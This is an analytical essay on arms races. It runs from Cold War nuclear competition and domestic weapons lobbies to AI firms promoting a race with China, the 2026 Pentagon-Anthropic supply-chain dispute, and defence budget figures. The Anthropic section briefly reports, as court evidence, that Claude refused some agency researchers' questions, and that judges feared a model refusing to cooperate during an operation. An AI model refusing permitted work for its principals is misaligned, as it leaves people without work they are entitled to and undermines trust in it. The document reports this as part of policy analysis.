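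But the Cold War is only one rivalry, and its peaceful outcome does not mean that the risk was low. If the chance of war had been 1% in each of the 42 years from the first Soviet bomb in 1949 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, the chance of avoiding war throughout would have been about 66%. At 3% a year it would have been about 28%, and at 10% a year about 1%. The record therefore makes a very high yearly risk unlikely, but it is consistent with both a safe rivalry and one with an even chance of disaster over the whole period. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and false alarms in the warning systems added dangers that neither government had chosen.

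The long peace also does not show that the race was necessary. A few hundred weapons that could survive an attack might have deterred both sides as well as tens of thousands did. American leaders spent years preparing for a surprise missile attack that never came, but for most of that time the Soviets, who had four launchers in 1961, did not have the missiles to carry one out. The lack of an attack in those years may be due partly to a Soviet decision that nobody in Washington knew about, and not only to deterrence.

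## How do armed forces, firms and laboratories drive weapons competition?

Fear of the other side explains part of why the United States and the Soviet Union built far more nuclear weapons than deterrence probably required. Many historians and political scientists look for the rest of the explanation within each country, among the people who design, build, buy and operate weapons. These people can drive an arms race without wanting one, or wanting a war, if they want their own programmes to continue and know more about them than the politicians who decide.

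President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave the best-known warning in his farewell broadcast on 17 January 1961. He told Americans to guard against the "unwarranted influence" of "the military-industrial complex", meaning the armed services, contractors, laboratories and politicians who share an interest in weapons spending. Before the Second World War the United States had no permanent arms industry. By 1961 its defence establishment employed three and a half million people, and military spending exceeded the net income of all American corporations. Eisenhower thought the country needed this industry, but he had spent years resisting demands from people with an interest in the spending, who wanted money to close a bomber gap and a missile gap that he doubted existed. He also warned that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite".

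### How interests at home produce weapons

Armed services compete with each other for money and missions. In the 1950s the US Army and Air Force developed separate missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles, the Jupiter and the Thor, although either would have been enough. After Sputnik the government put both into production. The Navy's views on nuclear strategy changed with its weapons. In 1949 admirals told Congress that the Air Force's plan to bomb Soviet cities was immoral and would not work. A decade later the Navy had Polaris, a submarine-launched missile too inaccurate to hit much except cities, and its officers came to view bombing them more favourably. Rivalry can also expose bad claims, as when Army intelligence disputed the Air Force's count of Soviet bombers, but the easiest way for politicians to settle a quarrel between two services is to pay for both programmes.

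Contractors need work for their factories. The political scientist James Kurth argued in the early 1970s that large aerospace firms tended to receive a new contract just as an old one was running out, usually for a similar product. Lockheed, for example, went from Polaris to its successor, Poseidon. Kurth called this the "follow-on imperative", and he also noticed that the government tended to rescue firms in financial trouble. General Dynamics fits both patterns. Its Fort Worth plant was finishing the B-58 bomber, and the company had lost over $400 million on airliners, when it won the F-111 contract in November 1962, even though the Pentagon's evaluators had preferred Boeing's design.

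However, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said he chose General Dynamics because the Air Force and Navy versions of its aircraft shared more parts, and that may have been his real reason. Large firms finish contracts every few years, so a new one will often come when a firm needs it, purely by chance. A government may also sensibly pay to keep a skilled workforce together. In the 1990s the United States built a third Seawolf submarine largely to preserve the shipyard, although it had designed the class to fight the Soviet navy.

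Laboratories are the first to know what weapon might be possible next. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, came to believe that weapons scientists usually propose an improvement before officers see a need for it. In 1956 Edward Teller told a Navy study group that his laboratory, Livermore in California, could make a warhead light enough for a small submarine missile. The Navy planned Polaris around this promise, and Livermore produced the warhead. In the 1980s Teller told the Reagan administration that an X-ray laser, which would use a nuclear explosion to shoot down missiles, was nearly ready for engineering, but the laser never worked. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons work at Livermore, wrote letters correcting Teller's claims, but the laboratory's director would not let him send them, and Woodruff resigned his post in 1985. Officials in Washington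 could not easily tell that Teller's promise about the laser was less reliable than his promise about the warhead.

Threat estimates had a similar problem, because the US Air Force both estimated Soviet forces and asked for American ones to match. Rendall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jack Snyder, write that groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition repeatedly exaggerate foreign threats. Most of these people are probably sincere. An analyst has more reason to worry about missing a real missile force, which would leave the country exposed, than about predicting missiles that never appear, which is merely cautious.

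Legislators want jobs for their districts, which gives contractors a reason to spread work widely. Rockwell, which built the B-1 bomber, had subcontractors in 48 states. President Carter cancelled the bomber in 1977, and President Reagan revived it four years later. But Richard Fleisher found in a 1985 study that senators' ideology predicted their votes on the B-1 better than the money their states stood to gain. Local jobs may matter more for keeping an established programme alive than for starting one.

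The Soviet Union had a similar problem, even though it had no shareholders or contested elections. Rival design bureaus, state organisations that each worked under a chief designer, competed to build its missiles. One chief designer, Vladimir Chelomei, gave Khrushchev's son a job. By the late 1960s Chelomei and another designer, Mikhail Yangel, both wanted to build the next generation of intercontinental missiles, and each had patrons in the leadership. Participants called the quarrel "the little civil war". Leonid Brezhnev settled it in 1969 by letting both go ahead, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed missiles from both bureaus. This compromise accounted for part of what American analysts, counting the new types, saw as a determined build-up.

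### The hydrogen bomb decision

The hydrogen bomb is a good case for separating domestic pressure from foreign threat, because both were strong. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and has no obvious limit on its power. Teller had wanted to build one since 1942. After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, he pressed for a crash programme with Ernest Lawrence, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy.

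The commission's scientific advisers, under Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October. All eight who attended opposed a crash programme, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. They objected that few military targets were big enough to need such a weapon, and that the work would take resources from atomic bombs. Six of them wrote that the United States should never build it, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They thought American atomic bombs would still deter the Soviets if the Soviets got one.

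The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They expected instruments to detect a full-scale test, so a government that broke the pledge would probably be caught before it had a usable weapon.

The Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed services, replied that it would be intolerable if only the Soviet Union had one. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for a recommendation. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he said that in that case he had no choice but to go ahead.

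A Soviet group under the physicist Igor Tamm, which included Andrei Sakharov, had started work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, more than a year before the American debate. The Americans exploded their first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity.

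Truman was right about his rival, as Groves had not been in 1944, but it is less clear that he was right to hurry. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited for a Soviet test before starting its crash programme, because it would have been behind only briefly, if at all. In November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons, more powerful than the bomb the Soviets tested the following August, and by 1953 it had over a thousand atomic weapons. York was writing with hindsight, though, and nobody in 1950 knew how quickly the Soviets would progress.

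The advocates did not know how to build a hydrogen bomb either. Calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's design would not work, and he and Stanislaw Ulam did not find a better one until 1951. Teller still complained that Los Alamos was too slow, and with Air Force support he won a second weapons laboratory. Livermore opened in September 1952, two months before Los Alamos exploded the first hydrogen device. The United States then had two laboratories competing to design warheads, and it kept both after the emergency had passed.

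The strongest opponents of the hydrogen bomb were also insiders. Oppenheimer's committee included several of the people who had built the first atomic bombs, so having a stake in weapons work did not determine their views. But dissent could damage a career. In 1954 the government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb featured heavily.

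### Who wanted accurate missiles?

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, traced a slower kind of competition in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half the warheads should land. This radius was about two nautical miles for the first Polaris missile in 1960 and about 100 metres for the MX, which the Air Force fielded in 1986.

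Such precision matters little against a city but a great deal against a missile in a concrete silo. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of the explosion's power, so halving the miss distance is worth as much as multiplying the power by eight. A warhead of 125 kilotons that lands 200 metres away threatens a silo about as much as one of 1,000 kilotons that lands 400 metres away. Accurate missiles can therefore make missiles in silos almost as risky in a crisis as the exposed ones Wohlstetter worried about.

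Missiles became more accurate because people worked at it, not simply because technology improved. MacKenzie's best evidence for this comes from airliners, which used similar gyroscopes to navigate. Airlines wanted reliability and low cost, so their accuracy levelled off at an error of about one nautical mile per hour of flight. In missiles, Charles Stark Draper, who ran a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), promoted ever better guidance, and the Air Force wanted to hit military targets. The Navy cared less about accuracy at first, and only with a later missile, Trident II, did it seek a weapon accurate enough to destroy missile silos.

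In MacKenzie's account, Draper needed customers and the Air Force needed a president and Congress willing to pay, so their demands and his designs developed together. MacKenzie did not conclude that engineers had taken control of policy. He also noticed that the managers and officers who depended on the missiles were often more certain of their accuracy than the designers were. The designers knew how many assumptions lay behind the figures, partly because nobody had fired test missiles along the wartime routes over the North Pole. Buyers of military AI could easily make the same mistake and trust a system more than its designers do.

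### Do foreign threats explain more?

Sceptics of Eisenhower's warning point out that American military spending has mostly risen and fallen with events abroad. The shares of GDP below are approximate.

| Year | Military share of GDP | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| **1950** | 5% | Demobilisation after the Second World War |
| **1953** | 14% | War in Korea |
| **1979** | 4.5% | Withdrawal from Vietnam and better relations with Moscow |
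| **1986** | 6% | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and renewed tension |
| **1999** | 3% | Collapse of the Soviet Union |
| **2010** | 4.5% | Wars in Afghanistan and Iraq |

*How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for Chatham House, describes how defence spending dropped steeply after the Cold War and the industry shrank to a few large companies. Contractors would hardly have allowed that drop if they decided total spending, so the sceptics are largely right on this point. Domestic interests explain more about which weapons a government buys, why it sometimes buys two of the same kind, and why programmes continue after the original reasons for them have gone.

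The two explanations also combine, because weapons built under domestic pressure in one country can look like a threat to another. In Richardson's equations, domestic pressure raises the constant *g*, the part of a state's arming that does not depend on its rival. In the earlier example with moderate reactions, both constants were 10 and each state settled at 20. If a weapons lobby in the first state adds 5 to its constant, that state settles at 26.7 and its rival at 23.3. The rival arms more only because the first state did, and the first state's lobby can then cite the rival's increase.

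### A different kind of contractor

*How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) argues that interests at home also shape the present contest over technology, and traces American, Chinese and European strategies partly to each side's constitution and legal institutions. But the firms involved are unlike the old arms makers. During the Cold War, government money paid for much of the early work on semiconductors, GPS and the internet, which later reached civilian buyers. AI has mostly moved from civilian to military use.

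| | Main customers | Who pays for development | Main interest in military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold War contractor, such as Lockheed** | The government | Mostly the government | Keeping factories and design teams busy |
| **Venture-funded arms maker, such as Anduril or Helsing** | Armed forces | Investors first | Growing fast enough to satisfy investors |
| **Data firm, such as Palantir** | Governments and companies | The firm and its customers | Long contracts to run a customer's data systems |
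| **AI laboratory, such as OpenAI or Anthropic** | Businesses and consumers | Investors and civilian sales | Some income, along with influence and prestige |

Kurth's argument about idle factories applies only weakly to AI laboratories. Bego reports that large American technology companies invested over $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, while the Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024. Military contracts of that size could not keep those data centres busy. Kurth's argument about rescues may apply better. Investors increasingly doubt that the spending will pay off, and Bego expects strategic rivalry to put pressure on governments to prop up the market. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly calls talk of an arms race a critical asset that wins American firms government patronage.

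Venture-funded arms makers have more to lose than Cold War contractors did if armed forces don't want their weapons. Venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. A Cold War contractor usually waited for the government to order a new weapon, but a start-up that has already spent its investors' money on an autonomous drone has to persuade armed forces that they need one. Although this may be good for taxpayers, who don't pay for the failures, it gives the company a strong reason to advertise the threat its product is meant to counter.

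### From protest to partnership

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to speed up its use of AI, beginning with software that picks out objects in drone video. When Google's involvement became public in 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The contract was small and Google earned its money elsewhere, so it had more to lose if skilled staff, who were scarce, left.

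Their victory affected the Pentagon less than it affected Google, because Palantir and others continued the work, which grew into the Maven Smart System. Similarly, MIT gave up Draper's laboratory in 1973 after student protests, but the laboratory became independent and continued to design missile guidance.

Other companies later relaxed their rules. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic agreed to supply them with its AI model, Claude, through Palantir. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its three million staff. By April 2026, according to Bego, it included models from Google, OpenAI,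 xAI and Anthropic.

Government contracts offer money and prestige, but Bego thinks technology firms' closer ties to the US government have also become ideological. Companies that once presented themselves as neutral and global now offer to defend American power. Palantir claimed in a 2026 manifesto that Silicon Valley "owes a moral debt" to the country that made it possible, and technology executives have joined the Army as officers. The invasion of Ukraine gave many people in the industry a better reason for these ties, since commercial drones and satellite links were helping a country defend itself. Bego warns that if governments and firms come to depend on each other, both may feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush out harmful systems. Joe Biden spoke of a possible "tech-industrial complex" in his farewell address in January 2025.

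### Selling the race

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme for AI as capable as people, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that he was making a sales pitch. The New Yorker first reported the story, which also appears in Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That article is based largely on *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. The paper traces how technology firms used the idea of a race with China to seek contracts, export controls and lighter regulation.

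Some examples from AI closely resemble the missile gap. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold its services to the Pentagon and won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. After President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America had to win "the AI War". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay urging the United States to build enormous computing capacity to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres.

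Firms have also used the argument to oppose regulation. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when senators questioned him about a privacy scandal. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often invoked competition between countries. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill to require safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but the website's influence is hard to judge because his main stated objection was that the bill's rules depended on the size and cost of AI models rather than on how people used them.

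When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) shows that Anthropic and Google also framed their submissions around national security or global competition. The paper objects that this turns ordinary policy choices into questions of national survival. A company that might lose an argument for a copyright exemption on its merits has a better chance if it presents the alternative as Chinese supremacy.

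The companies disagree about how to beat China, much as the armed services once competed for money despite agreeing about Soviet power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The US government has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips. Rendall and colleagues take this as evidence that Washington is not consistently racing. The loosening also suggests that a powerful firm can pull policy away from a race when it wants to sell to the rival country.

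A claim can still be true when the people making it stand to gain from it. British shipbuilders profited from the naval race with Germany, and Germany really was building a fleet. Some technology leaders clearly believe what they say about China, and people with no shares in AI companies share their fears. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an earlier argument in which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for global dominance a fiction. That claim depends on evidence about China, which lobbying records cannot provide. The records do show that much of Washington's information comes from people who gain if officials are alarmed. Several of those people have also joined the government. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology officials, was previously a managing director at Scale AI.

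Describing AI development as a race may help to create one. The China specialist Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the US administration published its AI plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

### China's military-civil fusion

China's government has pursued a policy of military-civil fusion for over a decade. It expects private companies to help modernise the armed forces and make the country less dependent on foreign technology. The state and the military buy new products early and champion the most promising firms. According to Bego, the People's Liberation Army has used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in experiments with drone autonomy.

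American officials often cite China's military-civil fusion policy as the reason for export controls. They argue that if the state can call on any Chinese company, any advanced chip sold to China may end up in a weapon. This worry is reasonable, but it can lead people to assume that the policy has already been carried out. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that Beijing was still struggling to put the policy into practice, and that it partly reflected Chinese admiration for how the American military worked with private industry.

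Bego describes a fear in both American parties that China makes better military use of its technology companies. Successive administrations have tried to copy this perceived advantage by expanding the Defense Innovation Unit, an office that brings Silicon Valley firms into military work. The American and Chinese governments therefore each encourage closer ties between firms and the military at home while seeing such ties in the other country as a threat. These ties may also lead foreign customers to distrust American suppliers, as they already distrust Chinese ones.

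### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is the best available test of whether AI firms push the state, restrain it or are pushed by it. The company was a willing supplier and had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the text of a court opinion.

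In January, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Trump then told federal agencies to cut their ties with the company, as MeriTalk reported. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's model Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

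The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the banned purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore largely about who decides. There is a good case that elected governments, rather than company executives, should decide how armed forces operate within the law. The government also worried about reliability. Its lawyer told a court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that distrusted the model could stop buying it.

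The government had made the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the first designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company, which she thought inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

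On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought its motives did not matter under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The evidence was that Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

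The legal dispute was over a statute covering suppliers who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that manipulation, listed alongside those other acts, must also be malicious, but the majority disagreed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), criticises the majority and asks whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a risk too.

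Anthropic's case meets all three parts of the test. The company pushed the state by seeking defence work and urging Washington to stay ahead of China, and it tried to restrain the state over two particular uses of AI. The state then pushed back with a penalty that covered its contractors' purchases as well as its own. A Cold War arms maker could seldom have refused like this, because it had no other customers. Anthropic could refuse because it had civilian income, and the obvious way for the government to press it was to put part of that income at risk. The refusal probably did little to limit what the Pentagon could do with AI, because the Pentagon already had models from three competitors on its own platform. If anything restrains those uses, it is more likely to be a law or a rule that applies to every supplier.

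The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, given its record in similar cases. A think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported the company. One argument from Anthropic's supporters was that its position strengthened America's global edge in AI, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

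## Are the great powers racing to build military AI now?

In January 2026, the month of his "any lawful use" order, Pete Hegseth also gave the armed forces a new AI strategy to make them an "AI-first" fighting force, according to Peter Quaranto's essay for the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame. Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote Hegseth's reasoning in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. He expected a race in which "speed wins", and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

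Earlier officials were more hesitant. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defence, said there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it", although he was asking for more money at the time. The new strategy is good evidence that the American government now believes it is racing, but we can infer little from it about China or Russia.

### The Beijing parade

*US, China race to build AI weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times investigation by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, describes what looks like a clear case of one power responding to another. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un watched Chinese forces display drones that could fly themselves into battle alongside fighter jets. According to three unnamed American officials, the Pentagon concluded that its own programme for such drones was behind China's. It also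 thought Russia was ahead in building factories for advanced drones. American officials pressed companies to hurry, and in March 2026 Anduril began making a similar-looking aircraft, the Fury, at a factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule.

The parade can explain the hurry but not the decision to build the aircraft, because the US Air Force had already picked Anduril to develop it in April 2024 and the company had announced the Ohio factory in January 2025. The Americans had also flown an experimental drone of this type, the Valkyrie, in 2019, so the Chinese designers may have been following them.

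The Pentagon's conclusion also calls for some caution, because American analysts badly misread the Moscow air show of 1955. A parade proves that a country has built a few airframes, but not that they work or that a factory is mass-producing them. The officials who reported the gap also belonged to a department that wanted more money for drones. On the other hand, American intelligence can now watch Chinese factories from space, and China dominates the manufacture of small commercial drones. A Chinese lead in some kinds of drone is quite plausible, but the claims of three anonymous officials aren't enough to establish it.

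*Mutually automated destruction*, a longer version of the investigation in The Indian Express, adds more evidence of a contest. Two American officials said China was developing systems that would let dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human input, and that Russia was building Lancet drones that could circle and pick their own targets. Intelligence officers from all three countries study each other's factories, displays and weapons deals. But the reporters found no clear leader, partly because many programmes are still experimental and governments keep the budgets secret.

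### Reasons to doubt that this is a race

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, a 2021 paper by Paul Scharre, denied that there was an AI arms race. Scharre accepted that the United States and China met most of Wallace's conditions. They were rivals of roughly comparable strength, and each watched the other closely. But he argued that military spending on AI was too low to count as an arms race, citing an outside estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

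Scharre held much the same view in October 2025, when he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI took roughly 1% of the defence budget. He called the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition". He thinks having the best technology, or having it first, matters less than working out how to use it, as armies once had to do with tanks and aircraft. If he is right, a country could spend heavily on AI and still lose to a rival whose officers use it better.

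James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, objects to the term itself, partly because there is no agreed way to measure a lead in AI. He reports that the American private sector had twice as many AI researchers as China's and invested almost three times as much, but warns that carefully chosen statistics can support any story.

This argument is good for AI in general but weak for drones, because anyone with access to the warehouses could count them. Hegseth expects the Pentagon to handle hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026).

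Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that an AI race has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept its methods secret. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country that speeds up its AI development may mostly speed up its rival's.

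But the naval race before 1914 had no finish line either, and a state can race for an advantage that won't last. Arbel and Tokson give strong reasons not to race, but those reasons don't show that nobody is racing. They also concede that a lead can last for decades when it depends on factories and practical manufacturing skill, as with stealth aircraft. Drones probably fall between stealth aircraft and AI models, because their designs are easy to copy but building a million drones is hard.

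### Defence budgets and the growth test

Under Wallace's definition, both sides in an arms race increase their military spending by more than 10% a year after inflation. On the American side, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) had $862 billion in fiscal year 2025 and $1,009 billion in 2026, according to its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). It has asked for $1,450 billion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

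But $350 billion of that request depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority. Congress had not advanced the package by mid-November, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for 2027 defense*. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the House had passed a resolution allowing only $60 billion, mostly for munitions and current conflicts. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, thought Congress had run out of time and expected a total closer to $1 trillion, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

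The table compares these possibilities, assuming inflation of 3%.

| | Pentagon total | Change on the year before | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2026, as enacted** | $1,009 billion | +17% | +14% |
| **2027, full request** | $1,450 billion | +44% | +40% |
| **2027, regular request plus the House's $60 billion** | $1,160 billion | +15% | +12% |
| **2027, regular request only** | $1,100 billion | +9% | +6% |
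| **2027, if Coons is right** | About $1,000 billion | −1% | −4% |

The United States passed the threshold in 2026, but it is unclear whether it will again. Almost all of that year's growth came from a one-time package, while the regular budget rose by only 1%, less than inflation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* reports that nearly a year after Congress approved the package, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. The committee's bill would provide the largest annual sum for defence in American history, adjusted for inflation, but this would be only 3.2% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

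China's military spending has grown more slowly and much more steadily. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose estimates scholars commonly use, put it at $314 billion in 2024, up 7% after inflation. That is faster than Wallace's historical norm of 4 to 5% but short of an arms race, and the spending took up a fairly stable share of a growing economy. The Pentagon has estimated that China spends 40 to 90% more than it announces. If the hidden share has stayed about the same, the growth rate is still about right, but a secret surge would not show up in the official figures.

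Russia's spending rose by 38% in 2024, to about $149 billion by the institute's estimate, which easily passes the threshold. But most of that money paid for its ongoing invasion of Ukraine, and people don't usually call wartime spending on soldiers' wages and artillery shells an arms race.

By Wallace's test, the United States and China are not in an arms race in overall military spending, because China's spending has not grown fast enough. A very large American increase would not change that unless China followed.

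### Budgets for AI and autonomy

The figures for AI and drones show far larger increases, but the best-known one greatly exaggerates the change. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that develops and buys drones, received $226 million in 2026, and the Pentagon has asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 242 times as much. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new sum brings together "all unmanned efforts", which other offices used to pay for separately. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), only $1 billion is in the regular budget, and the rest could be a one-year increase.

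A fairer comparison uses the Pentagon's totals for each kind of system. The 2026 figures below come from DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The categories may not match exactly from year to year.

| | 2026 request | 2027 request | 2027 without the main one-time items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous and remotely operated systems** | $13.4 billion | $54.0 billion | $14.8 billion |
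| **Defences against drones** | $3.1 billion | $20.6 billion | $6.2 billion |
| **AI and command networks** | No comparable figure | $58.5 billion | At most $12.5 billion |

The full request would quadruple spending on drones and other unmanned systems. Without the one-time money, that spending would rise by about 10%, or 7% after inflation, which is below Wallace's threshold. Only spending on defences against drones would clearly meet the threshold with or without the one-time money. That money is meant to last several years. If the Pentagon spread the unmanned-systems share evenly over four years, spending on those systems would rise by about 84% in the first year and then level off.

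Congress has so far chosen something in between. The Senate committee's bill gives the autonomous warfare group $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about an eighteenth of what the Pentagon wanted and still 13 times what the group had the year before. (Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems in October. Military Times treats this as separate from the earlier request, but MeriTalk places it inside the same $350 billion package, so adding the two would probably count the money twice.)

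Much of this money would not buy AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. That sum includes $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and thousands of containers, but only $4.5 billion for software that lets machines work together. People will fly many of the drones by remote control. The largest item clearly for AI is $46 billion for government-owned computing centres.

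China and Russia publish nothing comparable, so nobody outside their governments can calculate how fast they are building up their military AI. Some researchers told the New York Times reporters that China spends about as much on military AI as the United States does, but they seem to have meant the older, smaller American figures. In 2021 Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University estimated from public contracts that the Chinese armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They could not see classified contracts, and the estimate is now five years old. No estimate of Russian spending is reliable enough to compare.

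### Why the two tests can disagree

A small part of a budget can grow several-fold with little effect on the total. Suppose a hypothetical country spends $10 billion of its $1,000 billion defence budget on AI. If AI spending quadruples to $40 billion and everything else grows by 3%, the total rises by only 6%. The country would pass the test on AI spending but not on its whole budget.

A budget could also pass Wallace's threshold because of other spending, without any race in AI. Less than a quarter of the increase the Pentagon requested for 2027 would go to the one-time programmes for AI, drones and defences against drones. More would go to the defence industry, including mines and processing plants for critical minerals, and $36 billion would go mainly to repairing barracks and other buildings.

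Growth in a country's whole budget can be a poor guide to a race in a single category, as it would have been for the battleship race between Britain and Germany before 1914. But spending on any new technology starts near zero, so it can grow quickly without a race. When armed forces bought their first computers, their computing budgets must have grown by far more than 25% a year, and nobody calls that an arms race. Growth in a single category should count only if the sums are large and the rival's spending is also growing quickly.

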